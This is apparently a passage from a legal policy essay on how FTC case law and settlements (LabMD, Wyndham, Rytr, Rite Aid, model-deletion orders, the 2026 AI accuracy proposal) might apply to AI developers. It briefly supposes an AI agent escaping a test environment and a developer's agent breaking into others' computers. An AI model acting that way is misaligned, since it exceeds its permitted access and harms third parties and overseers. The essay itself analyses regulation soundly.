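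The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, set the order aside in 2018. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018), writing for the court, assumed without deciding that LabMD's security had been unfair. He objected to the remedy, and imagined the FTC trying to enforce it. If the agency said that LabMD's programme was unreasonable because it lacked some feature, *x*, LabMD would call an expert to say that a reasonable programme does not need *x*, and the FTC would call one to say that it does. The order would give the judge no way to decide between them, so the FTC could not prove a violation. If the judge ordered *x* anyway, the FTC could return to ask for *y* and then *z*, and the judge would end up managing the company. A violation could cost $41,484 for each day it continued, and Tjoflat thought it unjust to impose such penalties for breaking so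 vague a command.

He also described an order that might have been upheld, one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That order would have addressed the failure that exposed the file, and a judge could have checked whether the company had obeyed it.

A less noticed passage could matter more to AI developers. Tjoflat read Section 5 as requiring both consumer injury and a basis in an established legal standard, whether from a statute, the Constitution or the common law. He inferred that the FTC had taken its standard from the law of negligence. The Third Circuit had left open whether the 1994 test lists every requirement. If other courts adopted Tjoflat's view, the FTC would have to connect a careless AI developer's conduct to a recognised legal duty, most obviously the general duty of reasonable care.

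Law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2018) called the ruling narrow and "far from crippling" for the FTC. They also thought it had been a weak case for the agency to pursue, as their post on TeachPrivacy explains. The law review comment *Policing Cyberspace* describes the ruling as a meaningful constraint on enforcement. The professors seem right about the law, but the ruling matters outside the Eleventh Circuit's three states. A company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national AI developer that lost before the commissioners could take its case to the Eleventh Circuit.

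### Orders to keep AI safeguards "reasonable"

The FTC rewrote its orders after the ruling. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020) describes the changes in seven settlements from 2019, when Smith was directing the agency's consumer protection bureau. The orders still required companies to run a general security programme, but added specific safeguards against the failures in the complaint, such as encryption, access controls or yearly staff training. Outside assessors had to cite evidence for their conclusions, and the FTC could reject an assessor who did poor work. A senior officer had to certify each year that the company had complied.

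Suppose the FTC won a case against a developer that had tested its agents carelessly, and ordered it to keep "reasonable safeguards" in future. A year later, another agent escapes from a test. The FTC's expert says that a reasonable developer would have run the test on computers with no internet connection, and the company's expert says that few developers do. Under *LabMD* the company wins, because the order did not mention internet connections.

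The FTC could instead forbid the developer to let any agent under test reach an outside network, or require it to cancel an agent's passwords within an hour of the end of a test. A judge could easily tell whether the company had obeyed, but such an order goes out of date just as a statutory rule does. An order that specified a particular filter in 2026 might be useless by 2028 but remain in force for another eighteen years. The FTC defended its general wording in *LabMD* partly for this reason, arguing, according to the law firm Ellis & Winters, that a general order let the company adapt its compliance as the business changed.

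Orders that name a result, such as keeping agents off outside networks, should last longer than orders that name a method. Clear procedural duties can also support a vague one, because a judge who may be unable to say whether a testing programme is reasonable can still say whether the company hired an approved assessor and gave that assessor its records. No appeals court has ruled on the 2019 formula, and a company that agreed to an order has less reason to challenge it than one that fought the order.

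### Whether settlements make law

Because so few cases reached a judge, lawyers disagree about whether the settlements in the other cases amount to law. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) makes the strongest claim that they do. It argues that FTC settlements work much like common law, the body of rules that judges build up by deciding cases and following earlier decisions, because lawyers who advise companies study the settlements closely. Over time the FTC's demands became more specific, until some resembled rules. The agency also came to expect companies to follow good industry practice, require some minimum protections regardless of what they had promised, and hold them responsible for violations by others. A review of 47 cybersecurity cases by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, similarly finds that the FTC has built up a body of "reasonable" practices.

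Critics reply that settlements lack the features that make common law reliable. No judge tests the FTC's theory in a settlement, and a company may settle because it cannot afford to fight. LabMD refused to settle, and by the time it won it had been out of business for years. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law”* argues that FTC procedure differs so much from ordinary litigation that the resulting rules probably differ from the ones courts would have produced. *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, an article excerpted by the privacy blog PogoWasRight, adds that settlements do not show the public the limits of lawful conduct, and that the FTC does not generally treat them as binding.

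The FTC Act supports the critics on one point. If the FTC wins a contested case before its own commissioners, it can later seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, although they may dispute whether the practice was unlawful. A consent order does not give the FTC this power, so when the agency settles, it avoids a trial but gives up the chance of a ruling it could use against others.

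The Third Circuit seems to take a middle position on the older cases. The judges agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for working out what Section 5 requires, because they admit no liability and mostly set out what one company must do in future. The judges found complaints more helpful because they showed which failures the commissioners thought unlawful. But they doubted whether it was fair to expect a business in 2008 to read them, and the FTC's lawyer could not name a time when the agency had told the public to do so.

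If a standard grows clearer with use, companies should have had less reason over time to claim they had no warning, but the record is mixed. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* argues that companies still lacked fair notice after 70 cases. It notes that the FTC had almost eliminated the word "reasonable" from its 2019 orders but kept it in its complaints, including the one against the credit bureau Equifax. Ben Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, thought the new orders answered only a small part of the criticism. Solove and Hartzog have better evidence that privacy lawyers read the settlements than that the settlements led companies the FTC never sued to change their security.

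New agency leaders can also easily disown their predecessors' settlements, whereas lower courts must follow an appeals court's precedent whoever is president. In 2025 Mufarrige dismissed the previous leadership's unfairness settlements on privacy as "legislation-via-settlement".

### Whether enforcement reduced breaches

It is much harder to show that any of this made data safer. In defending the new orders, Smith cites a 2013 study by Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, which found that having an IT executive in top management was associated with a roughly 35% lower probability of a reported breach. Another study he cites found fewer breaches at companies whose boards had long-established technology committees. These findings support the decision to involve senior managers, but neither study measured the effect of an FTC order, and companies that involve their leaders in security may already be more careful.

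The record is good evidence that general words let the FTC bring data-security cases, but it is weak evidence that those cases prevented breaches. A direct test of prevention would have to compare companies under orders with similar companies that were not. The FTC usually picks its targets after a breach, so the two groups differ from the start. Breach counts also rise when new laws make companies report them. It would be surprising if four cases a year, usually without a fine for the first violation, had improved security across the economy. In 2019 the FTC's chairman told Congress that it had about 40 employees for this work, while Britain had 500.

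### The Safeguards Rule

In the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, Congress specifically required the FTC to set security standards for the financial institutions it oversees, mostly nonbank firms such as lenders. The FTC then issued the Safeguards Rule. The Third Circuit noted that this mandate relieves the FTC of some requirements of the 1994 unfairness test, since the standards may guard against mere "inconvenience" to a customer.

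Yet the first version of the rule, which took effect in 2003, was almost as general as Section 5. It required safeguards appropriate to a company's size and complexity, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC later used nearly the same words in the LabMD order. The FTC added detailed requirements, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, only in 2021. The trade association CDIA had expected this change because it read Smith's description of the 2019 orders as a sign of where the rule was heading. So the settlements did help to make law, but only a formal rule could bind companies that had never signed a settlement.

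Unlike case-by-case enforcement, the rule applies to every covered company before anything goes wrong. Under a 2023 amendment, those companies must also report large breaches to the FTC. Section 5 contains no such duty, and the FTC got the LabMD file only through a firm that had failed to sell LabMD its services. But a specific mandate did not guarantee quick action or prevent breaches. The detailed requirements came 22 years after the Act, and Equifax was already subject to the rule in 2017, when hackers took data on about 147 million people. The FTC's 2023 update also lists laws that let it seek civil penalties for a violation, and Gramm-Leach-Bliley is not among them.

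### How far the cases carry over to AI

Much of the reasoning in *Wyndham* applies well to AI agents. If a developer's own agent broke into another company's computers, the FTC would have a simpler case than it had against Wyndham, whose computers were breached by outside hackers.

The judges in *Wyndham* could compare the company's conduct with established precautions. By 2008 firewalls and strong passwords were cheap and familiar, and the FTC had recommended them in a 2007 guidebook. Developers have fewer agreed precautions for containing an AI agent, and some of the important ones may be only months old. The FTC could narrow this gap without a new statute by publishing a guidebook on testing agents. The 2007 guidebook was not binding, but it helped defeat Wyndham's claim that it lacked fair notice.

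The pace of litigation is less encouraging. Seven years passed between the first attack on Wyndham and a ruling that only allowed the case to continue, and ten between Tiversa's download and the end of the LabMD case. Security lapses recur, so officials can apply what they learn from one breach to the next company, but there might be no second case after a disaster caused by an AI model.

The rulings also leave open whether a danger that has not yet hurt anyone counts as substantial injury. In *LabMD* the administrative judge and the commissioners disagreed about whether an exposed file was likely to cause such injury, and the appeals court did not resolve the question in its final decision. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness charge against D-Link, which made routers and cameras with alleged security flaws, because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data had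 been compromised. The FTC later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the dismissal, and an AI developer whose dangerous model had not yet harmed anyone could cite it.

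## What settlements show: the FTC's AI cases since 2019

The FTC has treated AI much as it treated data security, bringing one case at a time and settling nearly all of them. Most of the cases are about deceptive claims companies made to sell AI products. In others the FTC objected to the data behind a model, and in two it objected to what the system did. Concerns about advanced AI are mostly about what the systems do, so the largest group of cases is the least relevant to them.

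### Orders to destroy models

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, got Facebook data through a personality-quiz app. The app promised users that it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which link to their profiles. The FTC charged the company with deception in 2019. The company, by then bankrupt, did not answer, so the commissioners decided the case without a trial. They ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. Lawyers usually treat this as the first model-deletion order. The company's former chief executive and the app's developer accepted similar terms in consent orders.

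Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, signed a consent order in 2021. According to the FTC, it had told users that it would apply facial recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but for most users it was already on and they could not turn it off. The company used some of the photos to develop facial recognition that it sold to other businesses. It also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Everalbum paid nothing, but it had to destroy the models it had built with users' photos.

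In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million over a weight-loss app that collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also had to destroy any algorithms built with that data. The FTC could seek a penalty for a first violation because it relied on the federal rule protecting children's privacy online. In 2023 Amazon's camera company Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete models derived from customers' videos. The FTC alleged that Ring let employees watch private recordings and used them to train algorithms without consent. Mufarrige, who criticises many of the previous leadership's privacy settlements, cited the Ring case in 2025 as an example of an invasion of private life.

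Model deletion takes away what a company gained by breaking the law, which matters more now that the FTC has lost its main way of recovering money in court. It also fits the *LabMD* ruling, since a judge can more easily tell whether a company has destroyed a model than whether its safeguards are reasonable.

Deletion worked for these companies because their models were narrow and closely tied to the disputed data. Developers train general-purpose models on a vast mixture of sources and cannot reliably remove the influence of one, so deletion could mean destroying the whole model. If a thousandth of the data behind a $500 million model came from a broken privacy promise, a judge might well find deletion disproportionate. A developer that had already published its model could delete its own copy without affecting anyone else's. If a model is good at hacking but its developer obtained the training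 data lawfully, this theory gives the FTC no reason to have it destroyed. None of the companies fought deletion in court, so no judge has decided whether the FTC could impose it on one that did.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to warn staff when a suspected shoplifter came in. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In one five-day period the system sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 shops, all for supposed matches to the same person.

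The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairness and did not need to find a false promise, because it could point to people who were injured by the company's facial recognition system and had no way to avoid the harm. The FTC also said that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had fed it poor-quality pictures, had barely trained the staff who acted on its alerts and had not tracked how often the alerts were wrong. The company, which was in bankruptcy, paid nothing. It accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images and the algorithms derived from them. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to test the system regularly and shut it down if the company could not control the risks.

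Rite Aid is the FTC's best precedent for a case about how an AI system behaves, and the agency could easily adapt the list of omitted precautions to a developer that tested its agents carelessly. But Rite Aid's system performed one task, so officials could say what counted as a mistake. The company had also bought the technology from outside suppliers, and the FTC charged only Rite Aid, so the case is a better guide to the duties of a business that uses AI than to those of the firm that built it.

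### Lies about what AI can do

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency's staff described three of them as old-fashioned business-opportunity schemes. The other two were against Rytr and DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

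Similar cases followed within months. Evolv, which makes AI security scanners, agreed to stop making unsupported claims about how well they detect weapons. Everything-PR, a public-relations trade site, reports that some schools also got 60 days to cancel their contracts. IntelliVision settled charges that it had falsely advertised its facial recognition as free of racial and gender bias. In January 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people.

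These cases continued after the FTC's leadership changed that month. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3% accurate. According to Mufarrige, the FTC alleged that the company's own tests had found it only 53.2% accurate on non-academic writing, about the same as chance. Workado had said it developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model was trained to classify only academic work. Mufarrige argued that policing such claims helps the industry, because customers adopt a new technology more readily if they can believe what sellers say about it.

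In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff and that buyers would earn back tens of thousands of dollars (FTC, 2025). The FTC announced a settlement in March 2026 with a judgment of $18 million, but the owners had to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. They also accepted a ban on selling business opportunities. The FTC had charged them under its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities as well as Section 5. Such rules make refunds possible, but they do little for buyers when the defendants cannot pay.

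Growth Cave settled in January 2026. Everything-PR reports that the FTC blamed it for nearly $50 million in consumer losses, and that one of several allegations concerned its AI software. Mufarrige also counts a $17 million settlement with Cleo AI as an AI case, but the charges concerned the company's cash advances and subscriptions and would have been much the same without the AI.

In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, which will pay a total of $930,000. They had sold a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through people's smart devices and target advertisements based on them. According to PPC Land, Cox will pay $880,000 of the total, and the money will go to its customers. The FTC alleged that the claims about the service were false. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over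 Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reported that the FTC also said a service that worked as advertised would have broken the law. To win this case, however, the FTC had only to show that the companies had lied to small businesses.

The table sorts 17 cases, counting the three Cox orders as one and leaving out Cleo AI. Ring and Rytr appear twice because the FTC used both theories.

| What the FTC objected to | Deception | Unfairness |
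|---|---|---|
| A marketing claim | DoNotPay, three business-opportunity schemes, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado, Air AI, Growth Cave, Cox Media Group | None |
| The source of the data | Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, Ring | Ring |
| The behaviour of the system | Rytr (set aside) | Rite Aid, Rytr (set aside) |

WW International belongs in the middle row but fits neither column, because its case rested on the children's privacy rule. Eleven of the 17 cases are about marketing claims, and none of the 17 is about the behaviour of a general-purpose model. For a study, the FTC has asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, how they monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. That study, the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy and its investigation of AI developers are not settlements.

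### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", among them emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021 it also wrote testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of September 2024, a user chose a language and a tone, such as "critical" or "convincing", and typed a few words. Someone who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got an enthusiastic review claiming that the reviewer's dog smelled better and shed less. Customers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews.

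The FTC counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 who had generated more than 1,000 and 630 who had generated more than 100. One subscriber produced over 39,200 reviews of replica designer handbags and watches in a single month. Another produced over 83,000 for moving and packing services. Even if the others generated only the minimum for their group, these subscribers generated more than 480,000 reviews in total.

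The FTC argued that Rytr's review-writing feature met each part of the unfairness test. It said fake reviews lead shoppers to waste money on bad products and take sales away from honest sellers, and shoppers cannot avoid the harm because the reviews look real. The FTC saw no offsetting benefit because it thought the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. It also charged Rytr with giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others.

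Rytr settled without admitting or denying the charges, as MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* notes. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes a 20-year order that would bar Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, and would require it to keep records and report to the FTC. Rytr paid nothing under the settlement. The commissioners approved the final order 3–2 in December 2024.

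### The dissents and the reversal

In her dissent, Holyoak mainly challenged the unfairness charge. The FTC had not alleged that anyone had posted a review written by Rytr. It had assumed that users published the drafts unchanged, and Holyoak asked why the tool would then offer up to three versions to compare. She also thought the FTC had ignored benefits to users. For example, a dog owner who read a draft that mentioned shedding might remember that the shampoo had made the shedding worse, and say so. She considered the unlimited plan weak evidence that Rytr meant to help people flood the internet with reviews, because subscribers bought unlimited text for all 43 uses. Even if Rytr had broken the law, she thought a complete ban went too far.

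*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) addresses the other charge. The theory behind it goes back to *Winsted Hosiery*, in which an underwear maker argued that its false labels had deceived nobody because the shops knew they were false. Courts later applied the theory to companies that made punch boards for illegal lotteries. Ferguson objected that Rytr's tool could also help someone write an honest review. If a possible misuse were enough, he wrote, the makers of pencils, paper and smartphones would be liable too. He compared Rytr to the maker of Betamax video recorders, which the Supreme Court refused to hold liable for copyright infringement because the machines had substantial lawful uses. He also argued that punishing a company for a product that helps people write threatens free speech.

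Ferguson conceded that he might have agreed to bring the case if the tool had almost no legitimate use. So his disagreement with the majority was partly about facts, and a trial could have tested them. He was less clear about what a supplier must know, because he made an exception for one that "knows, or has reason to know" of a customer's plans, but a few pages later wrote that the government must show that the defendant "knew". The difference matters for AI developers because a company that never looks at how people use its model may know nothing about their fraud and still have plenty of reason to suspect it.

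In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and try to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC set aside the Rytr order with the company's agreement, its first action under the plan according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Ferguson, by then chairman, and the one other commissioner concluded in the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation. It did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know what its customers would do with the reviews. They also rejected the unfairness charge because the FTC had alleged no likely injury and offered no evidence that the benefits were negligible. Since they thought the order protected nobody, they considered any burden on innovation too much.

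The commissioners adopted the broader of Ferguson's two versions of the knowledge requirement, so "reason to know" is enough under the FTC's current reading. They wrote that the original complaint acknowledged legitimate uses such as "creating an editable first draft", but the paragraph they cited says only that the tool produces genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. They did not name any developer whom the order had discouraged. Rytr had dropped the feature before the FTC announced the case, so the direct burden on Rytr was probably small.

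### Who was right about Rytr

The best defence of the original order was based on the tool's design and came from a public comment by Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing organisation. The tool asked for very little information and invented the rest, so an honest customer would have had to replace most of the details with real ones. Rytr advertised "four easy steps", none of which was editing. It set no limit on the number of reviews for a single business and apparently did not check for abuse. Consumer Reports compared this to the Qchex cheque website. It answered the complaint that nobody had found a published review by noting that the law covers practices "likely to cause" injury. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that also supported the order, stressed the damage that fake reviews do to honest companies.

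The objectors had a good case about evidence. The FTC could quote the drafts, so its staff could presumably have searched review sites for the same wording, but the complaint does not mention a search. In the Qchex case, by contrast, the FTC could show a court years of frozen accounts and cheated victims. The FTC could also act against fake reviews under a rule it had issued five weeks before the case, which covers AI-written reviews and can be used against the businesses that buy them.

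The FTC seems to have gone too far in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it condemned Rytr's tool itself, so it had to argue that the tool had practically no honest use, which is hard to believe of something that drafts reviews. In 2025 it found that Rytr had no reason to know of any wrongdoing, although one subscriber had signed up with a business email address and then generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. A narrower complaint could have charged Rytr with failing to limit or question accounts like that one. The remedy could have been a cap on volume and a duty to investigate, which would have left honest users alone. That case would have been much closer to Qchex, though the lack of published reviews would still have weakened it.

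Even a victory over Rytr might not have helped much against larger developers. Consumer Reports got ChatGPT to write ten fake five-star reviews of a Washington restaurant. It thought developers should take some precautions against this, but accepted that the balance of costs and benefits was different for ChatGPT, which has many legitimate uses. Anticipating every abuse would cost far more, and restrictions could block things that people value. Rytr's review-writing feature was about the easiest target in generative AI, and FTC commissioners still disagreed about whether it was illegal.

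### What a signature proves

The settlements are good evidence of what enforcers will try. The FTC was willing to charge a company over a biased or inaccurate system even when the company had made no false promise, and to demand that companies destroy models. The settlements also show that some companies will accept such terms. But a settlement leaves the FTC's legal theory untested in court, and whether a company agrees depends on what it would cost to refuse. Rytr took in $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. Settling required it to give up a feature it no longer sold and do some paperwork, whereas a trial and an appeal could have used up much of a year's revenue.

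The reversal did not test the 2024 theory either. Rytr had no reason to oppose the change, so nobody argued the other side and no judge reviewed the result. A future commission could use the same theory against another company without having to overcome an adverse ruling. The agency has given AI developers opposite answers, 15 months apart, on whether they must stop customers from misusing their models.

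Most of the companies were also small, failing or both. Cambridge Analytica and Rite Aid were bankrupt, and Air AI's owners could not pay. Amazon owned Ring, but that case concerned customers' videos and an access problem that was easy to describe. A leading AI developer would have far more to lose from an order that restricted its main product, and a much larger legal budget to fight it.

It is harder still to say whether the settlements reduced harm. Even if customers had posted all 480,000 reviews in the minimum estimate for Rytr, the loss of its feature would hardly show up in any count, because Amazon alone says it detected more than 250 million fake reviews in 2023, about 500 times as many. Compliance with deception orders is easier to judge because someone can check whether Workado still advertises 98.3% accuracy. But governing an industry depends on how the cases affect other sellers,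 and measuring that would require sampling AI advertisements from before and after the cases and testing whether their claims were true.

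## What a change of enforcers shows: the 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, which applied to one small company. Six months later it proposed a reading of Section 5 that would affect every company that markets an AI system. The FTC took both actions on instructions from the White House.

### The order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. In it he complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and said that some states were making companies build ideological bias into their models. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to "produce false results" to avoid worse outcomes for protected groups.

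Trump directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He directed the Commerce Department to list the most onerous of these laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state standards.

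Trump gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when the federal ban on deception pre-empts, or displaces, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Trump thus assumed that the ban displaces some state laws.

### What the FTC proposed

The FTC released its proposal on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, after a 2–0 vote. Its reasoning begins with advertising claims. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC quoted Anthropic calling its Claude model "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI calling its Grok model a "truth-seeking AI companion". From such claims, the FTC concluded that AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources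 allow. It also cited a report that more than 90% of users do not check AI answers.

In passages quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the FTC says that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate outputs and have no reason to suspect "undisclosed ideological objectives". A company that steers its system away from what users want or reasonably expect, without telling them, is therefore likely to deceive them. This applies whether the company is seeking profit, trying to influence public opinion or obeying a state law. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts.

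The FTC does not consider ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits deceptive in themselves. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks also raise no issue. The FTC accepted that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect them to.

A company can avoid liability by clearly and conspicuously disclosing its other objectives. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and a single notice that is later moved to the fine print probably isn't either. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

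Suppose a developer sells landlords a tool that predicts which applicants will pay their rent. To avoid liability for discrimination under state law, the developer adjusts the model to reduce racial differences in the scores, but still advertises the most accurate predictions available. On the FTC's theory, this deceives the landlords, and complying with state law is no defence. The FTC adds that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation, and that a law requiring a company to deceive its customers plainly conflicts.

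The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). On 1 July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposal, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists the document as a "proposed policy statement". Comments closed on 31 July. Some web pages wrongly describe the statement as final. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026), for example, gives 11 March 2026 as the date of issue, perhaps because that was the deadline in Trump's order.

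### Support for the proposal

The administration's best argument is that people cannot see how a developer has shaped a model. A customer can feel that a blanket is scratchy, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a pension cannot tell whether the developer trained it to favour some other aim over accuracy. The FTC has long acted against sellers who hide such things, and the proposal lets a company keep any design it discloses.

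Several commenters accepted part of this. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) agreed that motive is irrelevant, that buried disclaimers do not count and that steering differs from honest error. Sayyed also thought the concern was real, because people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had other aims. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that works mainly on national security, wrote in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems "becomes a consumer protection issue" as more people get their information from them.

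In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, support the administration on state laws. They argue that companies generally cannot build fifty versions of one model, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for the whole country. They cite more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. The privacy group EPIC gives a less alarming picture in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), saying that more than 80% of the AI bills introduced went no further and that most deal with narrow uses, such as deepfakes or chatbots for children.

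### Whether anyone has been deceived

Fentonmiller (2026), writing for Techdirt, objected that the FTC "does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". The objection about consumers is weaker than it sounds, because the FTC has never had to produce a victim in a deception case. But the FTC does have to find a misleading claim, and the proposal offers little on that point.

Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, an implied claim that is not clear from the advertisement itself needs outside evidence, such as a survey showing how people understood it. Sayyed points out that the FTC inferred a single industry-wide promise from different companies' slogans. Much of the language is what the 1983 statement treats as puffery, exaggeration that nobody takes literally. He adds that the 90% figure shows that people rely on AI answers, but that they could do so while still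 expecting developers to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC's evidence that companies distort facts for ideological reasons was also slight, and Sayyed traces it to one news report of an employee's remarks.

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by three digital-rights groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), makes a similar point. "Truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, and companies advertise the difference to win customers. The FTC had collected evidence that AI products openly have different aims, yet it concluded that consumers could not suspect that the aims differ.

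The FTC and EPIC also have different consumers in mind. In its rental example, the FTC considers the landlord, who wants the best prediction, while EPIC considers the applicant, who reasonably expects the company to obey civil rights law and not to discriminate. Both expectations are sensible, and deception law has no rule for which comes first when a tool's buyer and the person it judges want different things.

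The exemptions may matter most for advanced AI. Sayyed argues that a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal has been steered away from their objective just as much as one who gets an answer shaped by an undisclosed commitment to equity. The FTC exempted some safety measures without explaining why deception law treats them differently. The exemptions cover unlawful material and cybersecurity, but much of what a cautious developer withholds about pathogens is lawful to publish. A developer that trained its model to give vague answers about virology without disclosing it could not be sure of falling outside the proposed theory. But disclosing exactly which subjects the model avoids might help the people the developer is worried about.

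A neutral version of the principle would be useful because it would cover a chatbot that secretly recommends the products of companies that pay its developer, or a model that a company has secretly altered to praise its owner. According to the three groups, xAI's Grok has praised Elon Musk unrealistically and brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, yet the FTC has not acted against the company. They take this to suggest that the FTC would enforce the policy according to a company's politics. One company's treatment cannot prove that, but Sayyed also found that the FTC's examples of ideological steering all went in the same direction.

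### Pre-emption by policy statement

Federal law can displace a state law when nobody can obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The FTC's own proposal suggests a way to obey both. If disclosure prevents deception, the developer of the rental tool can adjust its scores as the state requires and tell landlords that it has done so. Sayyed makes this argument, which seems decisive on the first ground unless a state forbids the disclosure. The three groups say that the FTC has not identified a state law that requires anyone to deceive.

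Colorado's law is a particularly poor example. The state legislature had already repealed the version Trump criticised when the FTC made its proposal. xAI had sued to block that version in April 2026, and the Justice Department had joined the case. The legislature then replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC said in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". But according to the three groups, it mainly requires developers to document their systems and businesses that use those systems to notify the people affected. It divides responsibility for discrimination between developers and these businesses under existing state law.

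The form of the FTC's statement is also a problem because courts give limited weight to an agency's opinion that federal law displaces state law, especially if the agency gave it outside formal rule-making. The three groups compare the FTC's plan with a 2008 order in which the FCC tried to enforce a policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the FCC had not tied it to any duty that Congress had imposed.

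The critics disagree about what the FTC could do instead. Sayyed says that such binding effects would require a full rule-making, which took the FTC two to nine years in the 1970s. The three groups think that even a rule would fail, because Congress never clearly gave the FTC power to set standards for AI outputs. They also note that Trump's order separately asks his advisers to draft legislation that would pre-empt state AI laws. It is hard to see why a president would need Congress if a policy statement could pre-empt those laws, though the request does not prove that Section 5 lacks this effect.

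The proposal could still influence companies without displacing any law. EPIC says it threatens them with federal investigation for obeying state law. But companies face a greater financial risk from breaking Colorado's new law. The state can seek up to $20,000 per violation, so a thousand violations could cost $20 million, while a first violation of Section 5 ordinarily brings no fine. The cheapest course is therefore to obey Colorado's law and publish a disclosure.

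### Free speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. A majority said that choosing and arranging other people's speech is expression, and that it is "no job for government" to correct the balance of private opinion. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) and the three digital-rights groups apply this reasoning to AI. Developers decide what a model learns from and which answers to reward, so the groups argue that no neutral, unedited model exists for the FTC to restore.

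The Court has not gone that far. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion, "what about AI, which is rapidly evolving?" She thought it an open question whether a company expresses anything when it leaves the choice to a language model. The ACLU's comments (2026) also recognise that only some uses of AI are protected speech.

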